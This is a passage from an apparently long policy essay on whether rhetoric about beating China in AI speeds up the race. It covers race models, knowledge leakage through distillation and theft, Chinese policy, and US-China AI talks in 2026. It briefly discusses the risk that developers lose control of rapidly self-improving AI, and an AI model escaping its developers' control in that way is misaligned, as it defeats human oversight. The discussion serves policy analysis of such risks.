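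It also matters whose enmity rises. In the derivation, e belongs to the rival, because the rival decides whether to undercut. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so for them the difference doesn't arise. If America leads and the two sides' enmities can differ, the safety America can afford depends on how much China dreads an American victory. An advocate who frightens a senator about China does no harm in this version of the model unless Beijing is listening too. (Whether it is listening, and how it reacts, is a question about China that no model can answer.)

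American enmity matters directly if America falls behind, or if developers don't know how far ahead they are. In the versions of the model where teams have less information, each team sets its safety level by weighing its own dislike of losing against the risk of a disaster. Real developers have partial information, since they can test a rival's released models but not its unreleased ones. Frightening American officials therefore probably does some harm, though less directly than the critics' argument suggests.

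The two leading teams may also be from the same country. If both are American companies, D is the gap between them. Chip controls on China don't widen that gap, and talk about China has no obvious effect on how much the companies fear each other's success. Under the model, advocates have little reason to expect either to make those companies more careful.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are losing a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports exploratory analyses in which players' unsafe choices depended on what their opponent had done and whether they were ahead or behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes what appears to be the same game. A safe move advances a player by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance of ending after the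 fifth and each later round. The more unsafe moves a player has made, the more likely they are to lose everything they have earned. This supports the idea that a team that is behind will take less care over safety, but the risk in the game falls only on the player who takes it. The experiment also varied the players' own risk, not how much they disliked losing to each other.

### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

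In the model, the leading developer uses its whole advantage to improve safety because the model includes no other use for it. A real leader can also use its advantage to develop new products or get further ahead.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal to build a lead and later "cash in" part of it depends on the leader choosing to use that time for safety. The argument for waiting is serious. As *Against racing to AGI* explains, safety researchers may learn more from systems close to the dangerous ones, and advanced systems might do some of the research themselves. A few months of caution near the end could then improve safety more than the same months now.

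The paper's own view is that racing takes away more research time than this argument implies. If a race doubles the pace of development, each generation of AI systems stays at the frontier for half as long, and researchers have half as long to study it. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are useful only if the developer can stop when a test comes out badly. A lead would help with that, since a leader can stop with less risk of being overtaken. But if America gets its lead by speeding up, rather than by slowing China down, dangerous systems arrive sooner and everyone has less time. This objection therefore applies much more strongly to people who want faster American development than to people who only want chip controls.

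There is little evidence on how leaders use their leads, but some of it is discouraging. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence, then disbanded the team in 2024. Fortune reported that the company had never kept the promise. Officials may be no more willing to slow down. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Hegseth was talking about military AI and is not a safety advocate, but his department would have considerable influence over how America used a lead.

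Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, although Aschenbrenner expected Washington to use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime. They also note that a regime built on an American monopoly could empower a dictator inside the United States. So advocates who help build a lead are trusting later officials with it, and those officials may have accepted the argument for winning but not the one for safety.

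### Ideas leak faster than chips

The law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead would last long enough for the leader to use it to take more care. They argue that knowledge about AI spreads so quickly that the leader's progress often helps its competitors advance too.

Their best example is o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It worked through problems at length before answering, which made it much better at difficult ones. Researchers had long suspected that this would help, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether it would work at scale. Although OpenAI revealed little about its methods, the release showed competitors that the approach worked, so they could put their effort into it. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach.

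Rivals can also use a developer's work more directly. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's openly available Llama models. A company can also train a model on the outputs of another company's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic says three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models through more than 16 million exchanges. A government can also steal a model. *Against racing to AGI* cites a scale on which only the highest of five security levels would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, with AI companies generally thought to be at level two or three.

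In the race model, this weakens the case for America trying to win by going faster. After China copies a burst of American progress, D may be roughly what it was before, but any fear the burst caused would remain. America would then have more dangerous AI and no additional room for safety.

Supporters of export controls reply that chips leak less than ideas, and Arbel and Tokson concede much of this. They acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, because these technologies depend on huge investments and manufacturing skills that nobody can copy from a paper. They also say that policymakers may be right to seek a lasting lead in chip design, chip-making equipment, data centres and power. Chip controls protect this kind of lead. Smuggling has weakened them, but smuggling physical chips takes longer than downloading a research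 paper.

Still, a lead in chips is useful only to the extent that AI progress depends on them. Arbel and Tokson argue that America's lead rested largely on chips, data and capital before o1, which shifted part of the competition to algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate for themselves. *Against racing to AGI* adds that returns to extra computing power may diminish, which would make catching up cheaper than pushing forward. These arguments suggest that chip controls delay China's progress, though nobody can say by how much.

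A leader could pull away for good if its AI began improving itself and each improvement sped up the next. Arbel and Tokson doubt that such growth would be fast enough, partly because of limits on hardware and electricity, and they expect rivals to catch up once the rivals' own systems began improving themselves in the same way. *Against racing to AGI* raises a different objection, that developers are most likely to lose control of an AI that is improving this quickly. If so, continuing would be most dangerous when the lead was largest, and the leader would have to stop to benefit from its lead.

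### A lead that invites an attack

A leader that did keep its rival from catching up might face a worse problem. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept the premises of people who want America to race and ask what China would do if they were true. The premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this.

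If China can steal American research, it keeps pace and America loses its lead. If it can't, it may sabotage or attack the project before it succeeds, as Hendrycks and his co-authors also warn. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for America to avoid both outcomes. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it wouldn't be racing, and America would have no need to race. America might hide its progress, but huge data centres, their power supplies and the people who work in them would be hard to hide. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but that requires a close race, in which nearly all resources would go into speed and the safety margin that was supposed to justify racing would be gone.

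This argument addresses the weak point in Aschenbrenner's plan, which is that a lead large enough to allow much safety work also gives the rival its strongest reason to attack. But the argument is about extreme stakes. Rendall and colleagues think preventive war is possible but give reasons for doubt. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research.

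Arbel and Tokson don't share Katzke and Futerman's premise, since they expect AI leads to be temporary and of modest value. If they are right, China has little reason to start a war over a lead, so a critic of racing can't rely on both arguments at once. But a supporter of racing has to answer both, because the case for racing needs a lead that is decisive and that China will tolerate.

### If the less careful side wins

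One objection to American restraint is that it could let someone more reckless win. Rendall and colleagues accept that developers who disregard safety may build AGI first. They cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the worry with numbers. Suppose American officials believe that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. They also believe that if America holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination, which they consider equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will then build it, even though doing so puts everyone's lives at risk.

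The government's decision in this example depends on the estimated 20% chance of a Chinese project. If American restraint lowered that chance below 10%, the same government would hold back. Officials would build more readily if talk of an unstoppable Chinese drive raised their estimate, whatever China was doing. *Against racing to AGI* emphasizes that a country can influence whether its rival races, but takes no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race regardless.

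The paper's payoff tables start from the usual picture of a race, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. After allowing for the dangers of a race and the difficulty of turning a lead into domination, the paper scores mutual restraint at 3 for each side and a mutual race at 1. If only one country races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on these numbers a country still loses nothing by racing, because it does just as well as it would by holding back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. The numbers are meant to show only the order of the outcomes, and the paper also argues that cooperation brings further benefits, but the tables alone would not persuade a suspicious official to hold back.

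America can also respond to careless rivals without taking less care itself. Chip controls may keep them further behind. Rendall and colleagues add that a country can share what it learns about alignment, since it gains nothing from a rival losing control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Leadership language makes such sharing harder to defend, because an official who values the lead above all may see it as helping a rival.

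### When each side has to guess

Katzke and Futerman think the contest is better described as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for a mutual race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table fits their description only if the second country's payoff comes first.)

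With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Because that threshold is low, Katzke and Futerman say that checks on a treaty could be far from perfect and still work. But if officials came to see a rival's lone victory as a catastrophe, and scored it at −10 instead of 0, the required chance would rise to 58%. Dominance language could therefore damage trust by making American officials less confident that China would hold back, and also by making them demand more confidence before they do so themselves. As with the earlier model, this application goes beyond the paper, and the payoffs are only illustrations.

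More recent models cover cases where the two sides differ. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues have two states choose between pausing and racing, and assume that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. Unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the state that is behind can win by luck, and a catastrophe can do more harm than victory does good. How much a country loses by coming second is measured from 0 to 1. This measure includes hostility as well as factors that rhetoric can't change, such as how quickly AI turns into military power.

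Their formulas show why a lead may not be enough to get both sides to pause. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both paused, and a catastrophe would be two and a half times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the harm of coming second is at its maximum of 1, the leader pauses but the laggard races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. If that harm is 0.7, the laggard pauses too. A large lead makes the leader less inclined to race but the laggard more so, and it therefore works best when the laggard doesn't expect defeat to be ruinous. This is an argument for combining any lead with reassurance, which dominance language does not offer.

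The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Another author, Leonard Dung, also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* and the paper by Rendall and colleagues, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from losing control as fixed, and leave the case where the two sides hold different beliefs about it to later work.

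Other researchers have begun to let beliefs vary in their models. Roussel and colleagues report that Abraham, Kavner and Moon's RAND model, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, allows for beliefs about costs and how soon AGI will arrive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap" between players with different beliefs, and suggests that these beliefs could differ because some players invest more in safety research than others.

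*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) complicates the earlier finding that ignorance is safer. In its model, firms can agree to slow down, but they see each other's new capabilities only after a delay. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build by cheating before its rival responds, and the more tempting cheating becomes. So although secrecy may make a race less frantic when firms have no agreement, it may also make an agreement harder to keep. Armstrong and colleagues noticed part of this problem when they warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

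*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) has the model closest to the question of rhetoric, in which a country is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI and only it knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. Its rival sees a signal from it and decides whether to attack before the advantage arrives. A speech promising American dominance could work as a signal of aggression. But a restrained government might make the same speech to please voters, and a rival that understood this would learn little from it. Restraint that puts the leader at a disadvantage, such as letting inspectors into its data centres, would be more convincing than any change in vocabulary.

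## How American talk of winning is received in China

American talk of winning can speed up Chinese AI only if people in Beijing hear it, take it as a sign of what America will do, and change their plans. The security dilemma explains how that could happen even if neither government wanted a race.

When American officials restrict chip sales or promise to dominate AI, they may think of it as a precaution. Officials in Beijing can't be sure of their motives, so they have to guess whether it is a precaution, an attempt to hold China down or an appeal to American voters. If they guess that America wants to hold China down, they have good reason to spend more on Chinese AI and chips, or to cut off supplies that America needs. Politicians in Washington can then cite China's response as proof that it was racing all along, and ask for more of the measures that provoked it.

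Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race encourages policymakers to interpret "even defensive or precautionary measures" as offensive. AI makes intentions even harder to judge. A malfunction can look like a deliberate attack, and an AI system can act so fast that officials have little time to find out which it was.

Politicians in Washington can cite any Chinese success as a reason to race, even if it wasn't a response to American rhetoric. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks said it showed that "the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order on AI, according to Transformer. Nobody had shown that DeepSeek built R1 because of American rhetoric. Chinese support for caution can also become an argument for racing. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese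 scientists and called for international cooperation on AI rules. The head of the American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, replied that Chinese propagandists wanted Americans to stop building data centres, and that lawmakers who called for regulation were "walking right into it".

### A story that could make itself true

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on race narratives, develops the worry in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He disputes the claim that America and China are racing for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning AI so powerful that its first owner could overpower everyone else. He argues that China isn't in such a race and that the story is largely a Western one, told by American companies and officials.

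He finds it plausible that AI will reach a point past which the leader can keep or even widen its lead indefinitely, but he disputes that China is already racing towards it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which he lists the existence of such a point among the story's assumptions, along with the claim that AI can speed up AI research.

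The claim that China is racing could still come true because Americans act on it. If America speeds up in response, Chinese leaders may see a rival trying to gain permanent power over them and start the project that Americans feared. It would then be hard to show that the original claim was false.

People close to the safety movement helped tell this story, and parts of it may sound worse in Beijing than they intended. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for a peaceful ending, in which America offers China a deal once American victory is certain, because by then China's leaders will know that "their only option is to come to the table". Aschenbrenner meant this as a route to safety rules and stability, but a Chinese official could reasonably read it as a plan for China's surrender. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, the analyst Paul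 Triolo says that officials in Beijing certainly know the story by now, but probably haven't thought through what it implies.

As Katzke and Futerman point out, American politicians who talk of winning usually want a general technological advantage over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence. But politicians use the same slogans for both aims, so listeners have to work out which one they mean.

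### What China is trying to build

The Chinese government's plans mostly show little interest in AGI, as Ó hÉigeartaigh's view would predict. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its purpose is to spread AI through industry, help the economy and cope with demographic change. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released in March 2026, does include a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, and the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that outdoes people. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

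The Chinese government's actions fit what it has written. It has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, add that most influential policy advisers in Beijing doubted that AGI was imminent, and that China's top leaders had not made it a national target. The two saw no sign of a Manhattan-type project, and in their view the race to AGI is between American companies.

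The latest official figures also point towards adoption. *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, covers an industry ministry press conference in early December 2026. Officials said that more than 30% of large industrial firms were using AI, a year after the ministry began a programme to bring it into manufacturing. They also promised to work on powerful chips, basic algorithms and "world models", AI systems that learn how their surroundings behave. Progress on any of these could help someone build AGI, but it would also help a country that only wanted better factories and less dependence on American suppliers.

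Chinese laboratories are more ambitious about AGI than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it, and Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective. These laboratories have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt the American approach of training ever larger language models. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, argue that real AGI would need a body and experience of the physical world.

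A lack of money doesn't show a lack of intent, though. A company can race even if its government doesn't, and leading Chinese models are only months behind American ones. If DeepSeek or Alibaba reached AGI, it would matter little that the AI+ Initiative had left AGI out. The evidence counts more strongly against the claim that the Chinese state is running a crash programme than against the claim that Chinese companies are chasing American ones.

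Much of this evidence also comes from people who work together. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the article in The Wire China, and his co-author on a longer paper about the race narrative wrote the Transformer article. The Transformer article does quote specialists from other institutions who agree, including Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who says that the Communist Party still asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. *Against racing to AGI* reached a similar view in 2025, although it noted that some people believed a race had already begun.

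Evidence about what Chinese advisers thought in 2025 may also be going out of date. In a Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that a Chinese policy framework of September 2026 added loss of control to its list of risks. Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, has said that self-improving AI systems will require international cooperation on safety. People who plan for such systems presumably think that someone may build them. Chinese leaders could therefore come to believe in superintelligence for reasons unrelated to American speeches, and they might then respond by racing, regulating or both.

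### A commission asks for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, issued its annual recommendations. The top one was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commission member who later became an under secretary of state in the Trump administration, told Reuters, "China is racing towards AGI". The commission was not arguing for AI safety and offered no plan for keeping AGI under control.

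Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, examined the commission's evidence the same day. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he writes that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always where the commission recommends building it. He found nothing in the report to support Helberg's statement. He also found mistakes that suggested a weak grasp of the subject. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. In a single sentence, it defined AGI both as AI that is as good as people and as AI that surpasses the smartest of them, so the new Manhattan Project's goal was unclear.

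Lovely pointed out that the target in China's 2017 AI plan was an industry worth a trillion yuan by 2030, which is a normal ambition for industrial growth, though he didn't claim to know that China wasn't building AGI. In December 2026 the industry ministry put the core of the industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan. If the two figures measure the same thing, China passed its target about four years early without announcing any project to build AGI.

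A reader objected that a plan from 2017 reveals almost nothing about what Chinese leaders privately want now, since nearly everyone has changed their mind about AI since then. The reader also thought the technical errors in the commission's report were irrelevant, because people can misname a chatbot and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. Lovely agreed that the 2017 plan wasn't the best evidence, but replied that the commission's failure to find anything better was itself evidence. It would be stronger evidence if the commission had looked hard, but its report is long and contains so little about AGI that it probably didn't.

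The pseudonymous writer Gwern sent a longer reply, which Lovely added to his article. In it, Gwern relayed an account by Steve Hsu, a commentator who had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West, and who had recently met investors, researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu had found no interest in an AI arms race. He said that Chinese scientists avoided daring projects, and that nobody wanted to spend a billion dollars on one training run without enthusiastic backing from the very top. They were confident that if Americans achieved something important, China could copy it within a few years and sell it more cheaply.

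This evidence is third-hand, since Gwern was summarising Hsu's summary of his conversations. Hsu also said that Chinese science was extremely good at following up once the government set a clear target. If these reports are accurate, China might ignore years of American slogans and then move very quickly once an American company showed that AGI worked.

Gwern asked what America would do after winning. China and others would know AGI was possible, and America might have a year or two before they caught up. It could use the time to sabotage Chinese projects, threaten air strikes, buy China off with a licence, or just enjoy the economic growth until its rivals had AGI too. Gwern thought anyone who wanted to race should be able to say which of these they had in mind.

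### What a false claim of falling behind can do

Lovely compared the commission's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use its lead to blackmail the world or strike first, so they pressed for a rapid build-up. In 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had about forty. The army and the navy had disputed the gap but were overruled, and the government kept the real figures secret for years. The build-up hastened the arrival of missiles that leave a president only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack.

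Fear of a German atomic bomb had a similar effect. It led scientists such as Leo Szilard to call for an American bomb, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme of his own. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP in 1944, and there was never a German bomb for it to deter. The Soviet Union also stole secrets from the project, which helped it build its own bomb sooner. The article accepts that the scientists were right to act on what they knew in 1942, and that some sprints for new weapons are justified. But it argues that poor intelligence about a rival twice led Americans to build terrible weapons sooner than they needed to.

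Both cases show that a mistaken belief can make the country that holds it race faster. They give less support to the rest of the security dilemma, because the article doesn't show that Soviet leaders built missiles in response to American talk of a gap. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because the missile gap was a claim about numbers, and intelligence agencies could eventually count the missiles. Today's dispute is mostly about what Chinese leaders intend, which is much harder to check. Even AI capabilities are hard to verify. Missy Cummings, an AI expert cited in the article, warns that a country can easily fake an advance and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that doesn't exist.

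### Whose words Chinese critics answer

If China isn't racing, American talk might still persuade it to start. Chinese officials do complain about such talk. On 14 September 2026, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper efforts to govern AI. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, presents this as a criticism of Dario Amodei's rhetoric, although Guo names nobody in the quoted remarks. Amodei had just called for AI development to slow down, but said democracies should slow only as much as they could without losing their lead over China.

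This is the clearest case of a Chinese source responding to someone who argues for restraint in terms of American leadership. Amodei runs an AI company, so he isn't a typical safety advocate, but many advocates want the slowdown he was asking for. Chen's readers learned that an American who wanted AI to slow down also wanted China to stay behind. Chen interviewed Xin Qiang, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, who warned against using AI governance to lock in existing advantages or hold back other countries. Amodei's condition made it easy to present his proposal as a way of doing that.

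But Chen was writing for Global Times, a state newspaper that has good reason to treat any American safety proposal as containment and might have done so whatever Amodei had said. The article also reports remarks by Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson about staying ahead, and neither man is a safety advocate. The article is good evidence of the message Beijing wanted to send, but not of what Chinese leaders believe.

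Xiao's essay is more useful on that point because it is a Chinese scholar's own argument. Xiao worries that race talk makes it politically hard to propose cooperation without seeming to give up an advantage. The essay describes this as a problem in both countries and names no safety advocates.

The most specific account of harm comes from Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America. She was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If so, American talk of dominance weakens the people most likely to restrain Chinese developers, which would be a serious setback for American safety advocates too.

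But this is one remark by an unnamed person, and it was about the government's words, not those of advocates. Chinese supporters of guardrails also kept making progress. At the same conference, according to The Wire China, Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan on AI governance that called for safety and controllability. By late 2026, Thorbecke was reporting that Tencent had published an 81-page safety document with independent tests of its latest model, and that officials planned a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. Guardrails may have become harder to argue for but not impossible, or Chinese leaders may have wanted them for their own reasons. Thorbecke points out that a party so concerned with control has little incentive to let machines escape its control.

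She also notes that Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats from AI as American fearmongering. An advocate who stopped talking about beating China and talked only about human extinction might therefore not get a better hearing in Beijing.

### Responses to export controls

China's most concrete responses have followed American measures rather than American speeches. Triolo, a firm opponent of the chip controls, says that by May 2025 China had retaliated by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which makers of electric cars and other products need. Huawei was meanwhile trying to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own.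 He thought China was probably many years behind. His account of a rival's motives deserves some caution, but it fits what Huawei was doing.

Safety advocates are more closely connected to these responses than to any speech. The Cairo Review traces the controls partly to AI safety researchers who proposed governing AI by limiting access to computing power. Miles Brundage co-wrote an influential 2018 report that drew attention to computing power, and later co-wrote "America first meets safety first". Triolo says the early concern was misuse of advanced AI by anyone, and that in 2021 and 2022 it became a concern about China in particular.

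The critics' argument about language therefore needs some adjusting. If Chinese officials respond mainly to controls, an advocate who supports the controls in the mildest terms may alarm them more than one who makes fierce speeches but has no effect on policy. Language could still affect how they interpret a control. A limit on chips that applied to every buyer who failed a safety check would look different from one that its supporters described as a way to beat China. But nobody has tested how much difference the description makes, and a Chinese company that can't buy chips has to manage without them however the limit is described.

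On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in America. China's commerce ministry said on the 17th that it was "strongly dissatisfied" and would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead. The meeting still took place, and the Chinese summary of it did not mention chips.

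### Talks with a president who wants to win

China held several rounds of talks on AI with the Trump administration in 2026, which suggests that dominance language does not reliably drive it away. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's announcement that the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September. Xi visited Washington later that month. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The next meeting was due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

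Guo Jiakun, who had complained of fear-mongering on 14 September, was friendlier two weeks later. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes him saying that China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI, though he wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing it. Trump had kept talking about winning in the meantime, but Chinese officials evidently didn't regard such talk as a reason to avoid dialogue.

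The name of the dialogue shows how easily the two sides could misunderstand each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua still called it a dialogue on AI. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or "SI", for all AI, so a president who promises to win at SI may be talking about chip sales and chatbots. Safety researchers use almost the same word for a machine that could overpower humanity. A Chinese official who has read Aschenbrenner would need to know which meaning the president intended.

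Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes Bessent's November speech on the dialogue's purpose. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Xiao recommends similar small steps, including technical exchanges on safety testing and ways to communicate about incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

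At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's summary included a single line on AI, about preventing security risks and keeping the technology under human control. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Thorbecke called this "the lowest imaginable bar", and TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

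When an interviewer asked Bessent how America could agree on limits with China while trying to win, he replied that these were two very different things. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying of the race, "We must stay ahead", and describing Chinese models as dangerous, which he believes makes it essential that American laboratories remain at the frontier. He said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. When Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

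Bessent's separation explains why the talks could happen, but it also limits what they prove. An incident channel, an exchange of testing methods and a promise about military decisions don't require either country to build AI more slowly. The 2026 talks are good evidence against the claim that dominance language prevents all cooperation, but they don't show whether it prevents the kind that AI safety advocates most want, which would require each side to slow down somewhat and trust the other to do the same. They also don't show that hawkish language made the agreement easier to reach, as some of its defenders would expect, because the governments also had a trade truce to protect.

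Beijing also seems to judge American talk by who is speaking and what else that person does. Chim Lee, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that China still saw Trump, despite his slogans, as a check on harder-line voices in Washington. Trump gave it some grounds for this view. When reporters asked about divisions in his administration over how hard to press China, he said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there", and American media reported that he had put off tougher limits on chips. If Chinese officials treat his promises to win as a performance for voters, those promises do less harm than the critics fear, though the same words from a less friendly president might do more harm.

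Some American officials have also begun to offer reassurance. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that America was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" or regime change, though it insisted on a favourable balance of power in Asia. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that he thought the Chinese understood this. But he was talking about military strategy in general, and Chinese officials have as much reason to doubt reassurances as threats.

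China will soon be able to compare American talk of winning with American actions. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Miami in December, for the fourth time that year. In the same month, according to UA.News' *China to engage both US parties in Congress*, Congress planned to add measures to the annual defence bill that would track licensed chips, give Congress more oversight of sales to China and stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through cloud services. Safety groups had campaigned for some of these measures. If China retaliates over the measures but keeps talking to a president who promises to win, that would be further evidence that it responds more to American actions than to American rhetoric.

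## How the China argument is used against AI regulation in the United States

Talk of beating China can speed up American AI even if Beijing doesn't react, because opponents of regulation can use it to defeat rules at home. Almost every rule takes time or money, so once everyone in a debate judges policies by whether they keep America ahead, an opponent only has to point to the delay. Even a test that prevents a disaster does badly by that standard if it takes a month, because the standard doesn't include the harm prevented.

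Opponents of regulation also have easier evidence to present, because a company can estimate how many weeks a test will take, while nobody can say which disaster the test will prevent. Samm Sacks, a fellow at New America, described the result to Transformer as an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

### The Regulation Sacrifice

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the Regulation Sacrifice. His paper *Mutually Assured Deregulation* defines it as the claim that nations must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race. Its proponents assume that every month gained does more for national security than removing any danger through oversight would. They expect to deal with the dangers later, from a position of strength. Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" a lead follows the same order, although he wanted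 the lead partly for the sake of safety.

Most of Abiri's examples come from officials and companies. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and in the same speech warned about authoritarian regimes using AI. OpenAI told the government that state rules might undermine national security. Democrats largely accept that the United States is in a race with China. Senator Maria Cantwell said at a hearing in May 2025 that "we want to win against China". But they have tended to conclude that well-designed rules, rather than deregulation, would help America lead.

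Abiri sets aside whether the race is real and asks whether deregulation would make America safer if it were. He finds that the case for deregulation needs three assumptions. The first is that the lead gained by deregulating would last, yet the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The second is that rules substantially slow innovation, but he thinks good rules often help it. The third is that faster development would improve security overall. He expects it to worsen security, first through more hacking and disinformation, then through wider access to biological weapons, and in the long run through AGI that its developers can't control.

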